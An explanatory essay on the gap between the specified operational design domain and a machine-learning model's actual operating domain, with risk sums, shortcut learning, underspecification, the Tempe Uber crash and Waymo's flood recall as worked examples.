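# Can edge-case testing, tighter domain specifications and more training data close the gap between specified and actual operating domains?

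## The specified domain, the actual domain and the argument about closing the gap

Engineers who put a machine-learning system into a car or an aircraft first write down the conditions in which it should work. For an automated car, this description is called the operational design domain (ODD) and covers conditions such as road types, weather, time of day and speed. The trained model, however, learns its behaviour from examples, and training does not guarantee that it will work in exactly the conditions listed. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 paper by Philippa Ryan and John McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, includes a photograph of street art on a building. YOLOv5, a program that locates and names objects in images, had labelled the art a bus. No description of city driving would rule out a painted wall, and few engineers would think to mention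 one.

The photograph came from a stock library and YOLOv5 is a general-purpose detector, so the example shows that such an error can occur, but not how often a vehicle would make it. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* describes a similar error on the road. A Li L9, a large Chinese SUV, braked hard when its automatic emergency braking reacted to a car pictured on a billboard.

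### Three domains

Three sets of conditions overlap in these cases. The *specified domain*, which the standards call the ODD, is the set of written-down conditions that the system is designed for. The *encountered domain* is the set of conditions the system meets in service, along with how often each occurs. The *actual operating domain* is the set of conditions, whether or not anyone has described them, in which the trained model's failure rate stays within a tolerated limit.

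No model of this kind is right every time, so someone has to decide what failure rate to tolerate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calculates a rate for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Aviation rules allow a failure with minor effects about once in a thousand flight hours. The paper divides that allowance among the parts of the system and accounts for the number of signs on a typical flight, which gives the sign detector a limit of about two failures in 10,000 flights. If fog raised the rate to ten in 10,000, foggy airports would lie outside the detector's actual operating domain, even if the specification listed fog as acceptable.

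A condition is most dangerous when it falls inside the specified and encountered domains but outside the actual one. The painted wall is an example. The street is dry and the speed is legal, so a sensor that checks the written limits raises no alarm, and the people responsible believe they have dealt with city streets. A careful description of the domain does not keep such cases out. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a system on public roads, or in a hospital, will meet novel objects, vehicles or diseases even while it stays within its operating domain.

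Unspecified conditions that the system meets and the model cannot handle are also dangerous, but the specification at least sets a written limit that the system might detect and respect. A car specified for dry roads can pull over when snow begins. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, call it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay inside the intended domain, and they include a separate phase for operation outside it in their safety process. Sometimes the model copes with a condition that nobody planned for. This does no harm, but it is a matter of luck, because nobody has gathered evidence that the model can handle that condition. A specified condition in which the model would fail may never arise at the present site, but it becomes dangerous when the operator moves the vehicle to a town where it does arise.

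The *domain gap* is everything in the specified or encountered domain that is outside the actual domain. In set notation, it is (S ∪ E) \ A, where S, E and A are the specified, encountered and actual domains.

### Two differences that share a name

Some authors instead use "gap" to mean the difference between what a system's designers intended and where its operator deploys it. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the British engineering firm wrote with partners for the UK Department for Transport, calls for two descriptions of every low-speed automated vehicle. The ODD describes the conditions the vehicle is designed for, and a "target operating domain" describes the actual conditions where it will be deployed, down to the particular streets. Suppose the ODD covers roundabouts with a radius between 4 and 25 metres, and a survey of the route finds one of 3.8 metres.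 That roundabout is outside the ODD, so either the route or the design has to change.

A surveyor can find that discrepancy with a tape measure, because both sides of the comparison are in human terms. Ryan and McDermid mean the difference between the human description and what the model can handle, and no survey of the route will reveal it. A vehicle can pass HORIBA MIRA's comparison perfectly, with every roundabout on its route inside the ODD, and still take the mural beside one of them for a bus. The reverse also happens. If the model steers well round the 3.8-metre roundabout, the deployment departs from the design but there is no domain gap at that spot. "Deployment mismatch" is a fair name for HORIBA MIRA's difference, and it calls for a different remedy. (A third use, the "gaps in assurance" of Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for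 AI-based autonomy*, concerns missing safety evidence.)

Part of the confusion comes from the definitions. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates the whole operational domain from the ODD, a region within it, and separates the ODD from the finite list of statements that specifies it, such as motorways only, no pedestrians and below 60 km/h. These distinctions make the terms more precise, but Shakeri describes the ODD both as the region for which engineers design the vehicle and as the region in which it can safely operate. The dispute is about whether those are the same region. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they are, because engineers mostly turn to machine learning where nobody can specify the domain well.

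Ryan and McDermid's other example, a fatal crash, is harder to classify. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes a dry, street-lit road on an established test route that the car was driving for the second time that evening. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It labelled her a vehicle, then also an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. This looks partly like a model failing in conditions that any description would allow, but the designers' intentions also had a gap, because the investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in WHRO,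 2019). They concluded that the probable cause was the inattention of the human operator, who was looking at a phone, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. The crash therefore shows how a perception failure can contribute to a fatal accident, but it is poor evidence that the domain gap alone caused one.

### A sum for the risk

How much a hole in the actual domain matters depends on more than its existence. Pai starts from single inputs. A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same input every time, so it gets each input x either right or wrong. Its probability of failure is the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong:

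P(failure) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x)

Here e(x) is 1 if the model errs on x and 0 if it does not, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. For a camera the inputs are all possible images, which nobody can list, so engineers group them into conditions such as "pedestrian at night in heavy rain". Write p for how often the system meets a condition and f for the share of those encounters in which the model fails. The sum over inputs then becomes a sum of p · f over conditions. Weighting each term by c, the average harm that follows a failure in that condition, gives the expected harm:

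R = Σ p · f · c

Safety engineers use the same product in practice. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For sudden events, the method multiplies the rate of a scenario by the probabilities of a hazardous reaction, a collision and an injury. The last two factors together correspond to c. Werling and colleagues warn that multiplying averages can mislead when one factor influences several terms, as rain does when it both hides a pedestrian and lengthens the braking distance. The analyst must then split the condition into narrower ones or make cautious estimates. The sum also leaves out harm that intended behaviour or misuse causes without any technical failure, which *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats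 separately.

Four invented, non-overlapping conditions for an automated shuttle illustrate the terms. Here p is the number of encounters per 10,000 hours of driving, and c is harm in arbitrary units.

| Condition | p | f | c | p · f · c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing by day | 100,000 | 0.00001 | 100 | 100 |
| Pedestrian at night in heavy rain | 500 | 0.01 | 100 | 500 |
| Person pushing a bicycle across mid-block | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 200 |
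| Mural that the detector takes for a bus | 200 | 0.25 | 1 | 50 |

The total is 850. The mural has by far the highest failure rate but contributes least, because a failure there only makes the shuttle brake unnecessarily. Daytime crossings contribute twice as much, even though the model is almost perfect on them, because the shuttle encounters so many.

A tighter specification acts on p. If the operator rules out heavy rain at night and parks the shuttle whenever those conditions occur, the second row falls to zero and R falls to 350. Changing the specification lowers R only if the shuttle's operation changes too. If the shuttle detects the rain late and still has a tenth of its former encounters, the row keeps 50 units and R is 400. Werling and colleagues write that changing the product definition usually has the largest leverage on risk. The example shows why, since fully excluding a condition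 reduces its p to zero, and the product is then zero whatever the value of f.

Testing changes what people know about f. Suppose the developers had estimated only the first two rows and put the risk at 600. A test campaign then reveals the person with the bicycle, and they raise their estimate to 800. The new estimate is nearer the truth, but the shuttle is as dangerous as before. A test with no failures also changes only an estimate. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a sensor that misses none of 1,000 pedestrians gets an estimated failure probability of 1 in 1,002, and further trials would narrow the uncertainty around that estimate without improving the sensor. HORIBA MIRA, following the automotive standard ISO 21448, describes the first step as moving a scenario from "unknown unsafe" to "known unsafe". Only then can the developers improve the system, reduce its scope, or argue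 that the condition is rare enough to accept.

New training data changes f itself. If pictures of people pushing bicycles reduce that row's failure rate from 0.04 to 0.01, R falls by 150, to 700. But retraining alters the whole model, and a tiny increase in failure rate elsewhere can cancel the gain. If the failure rate at daytime crossings rose from one to two in 100,000, that row would add another 100 to R, and the net reduction would be only 50. "More data" can therefore mean test data, which sharpens the estimate of f, or training data, which changes f.

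The frequencies can change without anyone deliberately changing them. In a district with ten times as many murals, the original total would be 1,300 with the same model and specification. More generally, statistical guarantees for a trained model cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and the error can be arbitrarily large when the inputs in service are concentrated in a region that the training data cover poorly (Dietterich, 2025).

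### The argument against the three remedies

Ryan and McDermid state their objection in terms of safety assurance. *Verification* means checking that engineers built the system to its specification, and *validation* means checking that they built the right system for its purpose. A *safety case* brings the results together in a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, so the environment is part of the claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that, for AI systems in general, a good test result holds for the users and conditions tested, and applying it more widely requires more evidence. If the written environment is a poor guide to where the model works, every claim in the safety case is weakened.

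Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A written operating domain serves conventional machines well, because engineers can build components for a stated range, simple sensors can check that range, and a human operator understands the surroundings much as the designers did.
2. Autonomous systems built on machine learning lack these supports. The model has no understanding of its context, and its performance is highly uncertain even in the domain for which its developers designed it.
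3. The human description nevertheless shapes the training data and the tests, while the model works on arrays of numbers. Its actual operating domain therefore differs from the description in ways the description does not reveal.
4. Tightening the description, testing more edge cases (situations rare or absent in the training data) and adding training data all leave this misalignment in place.
5. So the three remedies will "at best" plug a few more holes. They may cost more than they are worth, and they may create false confidence.

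Both authors helped write *The Safety of Autonomy*, whose process depends on a written domain. They object only to relying too heavily on one, and would rather spend the effort on interrogating the model to find its actual domain, though they say they are unsure this is feasible. They also support retraining where a gap is severe and nothing else deals with it more effectively.

The text is a two-page position paper with one photograph, one accident and no data. The weakest step in its argument is from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Even if the misalignment is fundamental and no amount of repair will make the model's domain match the written one, the remaining mismatch could still shrink until R is tolerable, and a decision about safety depends on the size of R. The fourth premise also treats the remedies as more alike than they are. New training data changes the model, while a tighter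 description does not, so whether the misalignment remains after retraining has to be tested by experiment.

The conclusion contains three independent claims. One is that the remedies only plug holes, which is a claim about how failures are distributed. It would gain support if fixing one failure left similar failures unfixed, and if new types of failure kept appearing without slowing as testing and use continued. It would lose support if the failure rate across everything the system meets fell over successive versions, even if engineers kept finding new holes.

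Judging whether a round of repair is worth its cost takes a different kind of evidence: how far the repair lowers R, how much it costs, and what the same money would achieve elsewhere, for instance in a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is still in conditions it can handle. The answer depends on scale, since a repair that prevents a little harm per vehicle may be worth the money for a fleet of 100,000 but not for ten shuttles.

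The claim about false confidence concerns the difference between R and what people believe R to be, and it can hold even when the repairs work. In the shuttle example, before anyone has tested for bicycles or murals, the developers put the risk at 600 when it is 850. They then exclude heavy rain at night, enforce the exclusion, and calculate a new risk of 100 when the true figure is 350. The shuttle is now much safer, but the estimate, which was too low by a factor of 1.4, is too low by a factor of 3.5. To find out whether this happens in real projects, one would have to compare the failure rates developers predicted at release with their systems' later failure rates in service.

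## Why a trained model's domain does not follow the human description

The argument against the three remedies assumes what Ryan and McDermid call a "fundamental misalignment" between the written domain and the model's actual domain. If the problem were only a shortage of data, a shuttle's developers who had too few pictures of wet streets could collect more, and the model's domain would grow until it filled the written one. Which diagnosis is right depends on what the model learns from the data.

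### What the training objective contains

Suppose engineers want a detector that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. They specify "daylight, dry, urban" and collect images that match. People then label each image y = +1 if it contains a pedestrian and y = −1 if not. The network computes many *features* from the pixels x. A feature is any function f(x) that turns an image into a number, such as one that rises with the amount of vertical edge. The network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "pedestrian" if the sum is positive. Training changes the weights and features in small steps, in whatever direction brings the outputs closer to the labels.

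For a simplified classifier, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L = −E[ y · (b + Σ w · f(x)) ]

Here E is the average over the training distribution, w is the weight of each feature and b is a constant. A feature helps to lower L if it predicts the label, whether it responds to a leg, a shadow or a pattern in the camera's noise. The description "daylight, dry, urban" is not in the formula and affects training only through the images the engineers collected.

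Suppose, for example, that half the training images contain a pedestrian. One feature is +1 when legs are visible and −1 otherwise, and it matches the label in 95% of images, both with and without a pedestrian. A second feature is +1 when the stripes of a crossing are visible and −1 otherwise, and it matches in 85% of both. The average of y · f(x) is 0.9 for legs and 0.7 for stripes, so training gives weight to both features. If someone steps into the road between two crossings, the scene is still daylight, dry and urban, but the stripes feature counts as evidence against a pedestrian. If a bicycle also hides the person's legs, the detector misses the person. Dusk is outside the specification but may change neither feature, in which case the detector still works.

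Adding images of people crossing away from a crosswalk would lower the 0.7, but ten times as many images from the same streets would not change it.

Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, observe that engineers can work out what conventional software does from its design and source code, whereas the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The training examples have to serve as the specification. The National Academies add that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs, so safety depends on assuming that the model behaves smoothly between the examples it has seen.

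### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on different data, where the intended rule would still work. In one demonstration, a small three-layer network learned to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images of the same kind. When the experimenters broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training images, so training on more images of that kind could not have singled out the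 rule people intended.

The engineers could have ruled out this particular shortcut by choosing a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, so the experiment also provides some evidence against the premise.

Shortcuts are harder to foresee in real data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia detectors work at other hospitals. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the model did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image. Recognising the hospital helped the model predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

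In an invented example, hospital A supplies 1,000 scans, 400 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 20 of them with pneumonia. A program that reads only the token, and rates every scan from A as more suspicious than every scan from B, ranks a sick patient above a healthy one in 79% of pairs, counting ties as half. At a single new hospital it would do no better than chance, even though "adult chest X-ray" describes the scans equally well at all three hospitals.

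Researchers still disagree about which features common networks use. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave a standard image classifier a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. The classifier's top answer was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, whereas people go by the shape. Many researchers concluded that such networks are inherently biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a picture with conflicting cues forces a choice between them. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour systematically, and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape, though newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance substantially. Medical models relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Specialists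 were still revising their account of one of the most studied families of networks after seven years, so a developer can hardly expect to infer a model's actual domain from its specification.

Both studies also show that the features a model relies on can change. When Geirhos and Michaelis retrained the same architecture on stylised versions of its training images, it learned to rely on shape. Earlier analyses reviewed in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) suggest that the data, including the altered copies engineers add, can matter as much as the architecture. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts in robots to training sets that combine narrow, dissimilar collections. If one laboratory always films from the left and picks up cups, while another films from the right and opens drawers, the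 camera angle predicts the task. Engineers can break such a link once they know of it, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that even a dataset several orders of magnitude larger usually contains many shortcuts, because large collections also have systematic biases.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

An engineer who suspects that a network relies on crossing stripes or metal tokens can look for them, but Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks also use features that nobody would find by looking. They picked a new class for each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed the pixels very slightly until an existing network assigned the photograph to the new class, then changed the label to match. A person would see, for example, an ordinary picture of a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on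 unaltered photographs with their true labels.

Guessing would score 10%, and a normally trained network scored 95.3%. The network trained on the apparently mislabelled pictures scored 63.3% when the experimenters picked the new classes at random. In a harder version, they gave all the pictures in each class the same wrong label, so the features a person could recognise would lead a network to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%. The invisible changes therefore contained information that also helps to classify real photographs.

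One possible flaw is that traces of visible features leaked into the altered pictures. The critic Gabriel Goh found a small leak in the random version, but in the harder version a leak would have lowered the score. "Invisible" may still be too strong a word. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people, given a choice of labels, guessed the machine's answer well above chance for most of the manipulated images tested. The cause is also disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes an explanation based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

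The experiment adjusted images pixel by pixel, which nobody does on a public road, so its results don't give a failure rate for any vehicle. They matter for the operating domain because they show that a model's answers can depend on properties that a specification has no words for. A new lens or different image compression could plausibly change those properties while the street looks the same to people.

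Engineers can change the training objective so that fragile features no longer help the network. In *robust training*, they score it on whichever small permitted change to each image causes the most error. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a human preference on what the network learns. People have to be able to write that preference as a formula, such as a maximum change in pixel values, and nobody has a formula for "still looks like a dry street". Even for changes that people can define, robust training only partly works. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to manipulated images.

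### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training data alone do not determine which shortcuts a model takes, because training also depends on random choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that copies of a model trained in the same way can take different shortcuts, so they can fail on different inputs. Such a training procedure is *underspecified*, meaning that it can return many different models that score equally well on test data from the training distribution.

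The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. All the networks shared a drop of about 56 points, which is far larger than any difference between them, so the starting point explains only a small part of the failure in this experiment.

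A developer who tests a network, retrains it and releases the new copy has test results for a different model from the one released. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten models for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but chance alone would seldom produce such a difference (p = 0.007).

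Underspecification can also help developers, because if many models fit the training data equally well, some of them may have a better actual domain, and tests aimed at the specified conditions can help developers choose among them. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that models can be required to behave as desired without losing ordinary accuracy. A larger network, first trained on a much bigger image collection, also did better, scoring 55.5% on the same pixelated pictures. Chance differences between copies persisted, however, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

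### What failed in Tempe

The Tempe collision, Ryan and McDermid's second example, happened within Uber's written limits for its tests there. These limits allowed speeds up to 45 mph, urban and rural roads other than highways, wet or dry surfaces, and any lighting. They excluded heavy rain and snow. The NTSB reconstructed how the software treated the woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road.

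| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the neighbouring lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
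| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The changing labels are a failure of the classifier, the part of such a system that engineers would normally train from examples. This gap in the model need not have been fatal. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. It did this because of a design rule, not because of anything a network had learned. Uber, worried about false alarms, had also added a rule that held back braking for one second after the system recognised an emergency.

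The description left out jaywalkers. The design did not assign the goal of crossing the road to people away from a crosswalk. Even if the classifier had labelled the woman correctly throughout, the software could have predicted her path only from her observed movement. Uber knew about jaywalkers, since it trained its test drivers to watch for them, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them during automated driving. A fuller written description, carried into the design, would have helped in this case.

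After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, added crossing mid-block as a possible goal and removed the braking delay. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Volvo simulated the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which had been switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, and the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Both companies were replaying a known accident with their own products, so the results are evidence only that engineers could close this particular gap. The Tempe crash supports a weaker premise than the one it illustrates, because although the model failed inside its written domain, engineers did not need to align the model's domain with theirs to correct the omissions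 and rules that turned the failure into a collision.

### Whether newer models err where people err

Most of the experiments above used networks from 2020 or earlier. If larger models tended to make errors on the same inputs that people find hard, a human description would become a better guide to their domain, whatever their training objective. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming this, because the conditions that make driving harder for a person, such as fog or rain, are not necessarily the ones that make a model perform worse.

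The most direct recent comparison is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tested 18 current text-and-image models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the task. During 2026 the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong.

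Results from single attempts support the optimistic view. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, although the researchers had chosen the questions because they tend to trip models up. Individual people working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. However peculiar their errors may be, the best models now make fewer errors than people do on this material.

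The models score lower on consistency. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in total. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%. About 2% of Astra's answers were wrong, and if those errors fell at random, it would pass only about 70% of families. Instead, they are concentrated in a few questions that it fails almost every time. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly on every try. People see the four questions as versions of one task, but the model's domain includes some and excludes others. This is close to a direct observation of the misalignment, in models of late 2026. Models from different makers share some of these failures. In one family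 about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

People and models also had different strengths and weaknesses. People were least accurate on mathematics (76%) and reasoning (77%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while models ranged from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. An AI judge attributed 73% of the models' wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and a second AI judge gave nearly the same figure. More computing time for reasoning barely helped with these errors. It raised the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by only 3 points on vision tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical ones.

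The selection of questions probably exaggerates the contrast, since cases collected because they confuse models will make models look unlike people. Most of the pictures came from an image generator, and nobody measured whether a person would answer all 16 questions correctly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent model weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions, but its tasks were also chosen because people find them easy. *StateSight* (2026) has a more balanced design. Thirty adults answered 60 questions about spatial arrangements, and the study separated questions that were hard only for models from those that were hard for both models and people. It found some of each, so what people find hard is only a partial guide to what models find hard.

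Two systems with similar internal representations could group pictures in much the same way and still differ on a small fraction of them. A safety case depends on that fraction, so similar representations would not be enough to show that a model's domain matches the human description.

### Where "fundamental" is justified

The word is justified for the mechanism but not for the size of the mismatch. An objective built only from images and labels does not include the written domain, and adding more images from the same source does not change that. But stylised pictures, larger networks and robust training all changed which features a model used or how often it failed. Ryan and McDermid's fourth premise therefore holds if it means that the remedies leave some mismatch, but not if it means that retraining has no effect on the mismatch.

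Some systems have inputs simple enough for a human description to specify exactly. For a small network that sets the brakes from a measured distance and speed, "between 5 and 200 metres, up to 60 km/h" defines an exact rectangle in the space of inputs. Khlaaf and Ryan consider Reluplex, a tool that checks a network mathematically against written constraints, promising for well-specified systems like this. If the check succeeds, the network meets the constraints everywhere in the rectangle. They do not expect this to work for cameras and laser scanners, because nobody can write "pedestrian on a dry street" as a constraint on the raw readings.

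A camera above a conveyor belt falls in between. Its domain is no easier to express in pixels, but the lighting and the parts hardly vary, so training images can cover nearly everything that will appear in front of it. A shortcut that works in training will keep working until someone changes the setup, for example by replacing the lamp. The premise is strongest for perception on public roads and in hospitals, where the surroundings change without anyone deciding to change them, and a shortcut can stop working while every written condition still holds.

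## What a tighter domain specification changes

A tighter specification can reduce harm only by keeping the system out of conditions where the model fails. How well this works depends partly on what a specification can express.

### How engineers write a specification

Most definitions of the ODD derive from SAE J3016, a standard for automated driving from the engineering society SAE. J3016 defines the ODD but provides no template. BSI PAS 1883, a British specification, and ISO 34503, an international standard, provide a template called a *taxonomy*, a tree of attributes that branches from broad headings to measurable properties.

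Torens, Gupta and colleagues drew up a tree of this kind for drones, based on ISO 34503, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. Its main branches are the environment, static entities (landing pads, trees, buildings) and dynamic entities (the drone and any intruder). The environment branch includes weather, which includes rainfall, graded from none to cloudburst, each grade with its own measured values.

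Engineers then give each attribute a permitted range. They can add exclusions, such as "no snow", and rules that link one attribute to another, such as "wet roads only below 40 km/h". *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the attributes and their ranges a "taxonomy" and the links between them an "ontology". The links are harder to specify. An engineer can calculate how a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, but Christensen and colleagues consider links that depend on something as complex as the weather almost impossible to define beforehand.

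A working specification can be very short. In a German flight test, a drone used its camera to detect people on a landing pad. The detector's ODD had four entries: altitude (20 to 50 metres), speed (up to 10 metres per second), pitch and roll (both within 10 degrees of level). These ranges match the training flights. Torens and colleagues explain that people would look too small in the picture from above 50 metres and too big from below 20.

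That ODD applies to the detector, not the drone. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the *operational domain* of the whole system from the ODD of its machine-learning component. If a drone is fit to fly at night but its person detector is specified only for daytime, the drone can still fly after dark as long as something else checks the landing pad.

### Excluding, dividing and adding

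Engineers can tighten a domain specification by excluding conditions, dividing them more finely or adding attributes. Of these, only excluding conditions lowers the risk sum R = Σ p · f · c by itself, and only once the operator enforces the exclusion. Ruling out heavy rain at night cut the invented shuttle's risk sum from 850 to 350, but it also left passengers without a shuttle in those conditions.

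Dividing a condition into narrower ones shows where the risk lies, though the total risk stays the same because neither the model nor the traffic changes. Suppose the shuttle's 500 encounters with pedestrians at night in heavy rain consist of 400 on lit streets, where the detector fails in 0.25% of encounters, and 100 on unlit streets, where it fails in 4%. If each failure has a harm of 100, the lit streets contribute 100 to the risk and the unlit streets 400. The operator can then exclude only the unlit streets, which removes four-fifths of this risk while keeping four-fifths of the encounters.

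Dividing a domain into narrower conditions leaves less evidence about each one unless developers run more tests. If a detector passes all 1,000 independent tests in one condition, its developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below about 0.3%. If they spread the same 1,000 tests evenly over ten narrower conditions, the upper limit for each rises to about 3%. Getting the original precision in all ten would take 10,000 tests.

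Adding an attribute to the taxonomy lets engineers exclude conditions that they could not exclude before. Without an entry for street lighting, for example, they cannot exclude unlit streets, however finely the taxonomy grades rain. The new attribute does not affect risk until someone uses it to restrict operation, choose tests or collect training data. In the meantime, it makes the domain harder to test, because an attribute with five values multiplies the number of combinations of conditions by five.

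### Combinations and pairwise testing

Twenty attributes with five values each give about 9.5 × 10¹³ (5²⁰) combinations. Running them all at one test per second would take about three million years.

Software testers have long avoided this explosion with *pairwise testing*. They choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values from two different attributes appears at least once. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 4,750 combinations. Each test covers 190 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed. Programs that construct such sets need fewer than 100 tests for a problem of this size.

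The guarantee holds for a conventional program if two particular values together always trigger the fault, because at least one test in the set must contain both. It no longer holds if the fault needs three values. There are 142,500 value triples, and 50 tests can contain at most 57,000 of them, or 40%. They can contain at most 8% of the groups of four values. In Tempe, the car encountered a person with a bicycle, away from a crosswalk, at night. A pairwise set could include every pair of those circumstances without including all of them in a single test.

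With a trained model, the guarantee is weaker even for pairs. "Night" and "heavy rain" together describe a vast number of different images, and a detector that fails on 1% of them has a 99% chance of passing a single test. A complete pairwise set therefore has full *coverage*, meaning that it includes at least one test of each listed pair, but it gives no useful estimate of f for any pair. It also gives no estimate of p, because it includes every pair whether that pair occurs once a year or every minute, so the share of tests passed is not the share of real encounters that would go well.

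All this assumes that the listed attributes are the ones that affect the model's performance. The drone's four limits leave out light, for example. Torens and colleagues name time of day and image brightness as further properties of the ODD but don't model them. A drone hovering level at 30 metres at dusk would meet every limit, even if its detector had been trained only on daylight images. Engineers can add brightness once they think of it, but they would hardly have thought of the metal tokens in the hospital X-rays or the pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. A longer list helps when the model fails under conditions that people already recognise, as it may in rain or darkness. Someone has to examine the model to find its other failures.

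### Waymo and the flooded roads

The system also has to recognise the boundary early enough to stay within it. Torens and colleagues could check the drone's flight logs automatically because instruments record altitude, speed and tilt. They warn that this is not always possible. A specification can mention cobblestones, but a sensor may be unable to tell them from concrete. Floods are often hard to recognise in time, as Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, found in 2026.

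Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio in February, in an area of 60 square miles. In early April, high water caught one of its cars there, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. On the night of 20 April, during heavy rain, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove in. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) describes, but nobody was hurt.

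The car had recognised the boundary that night but lacked a suitable response. In the company's recall notice to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. A written exclusion of flooded roads would not have helped at that moment unless the software also had a rule for stopping at one.

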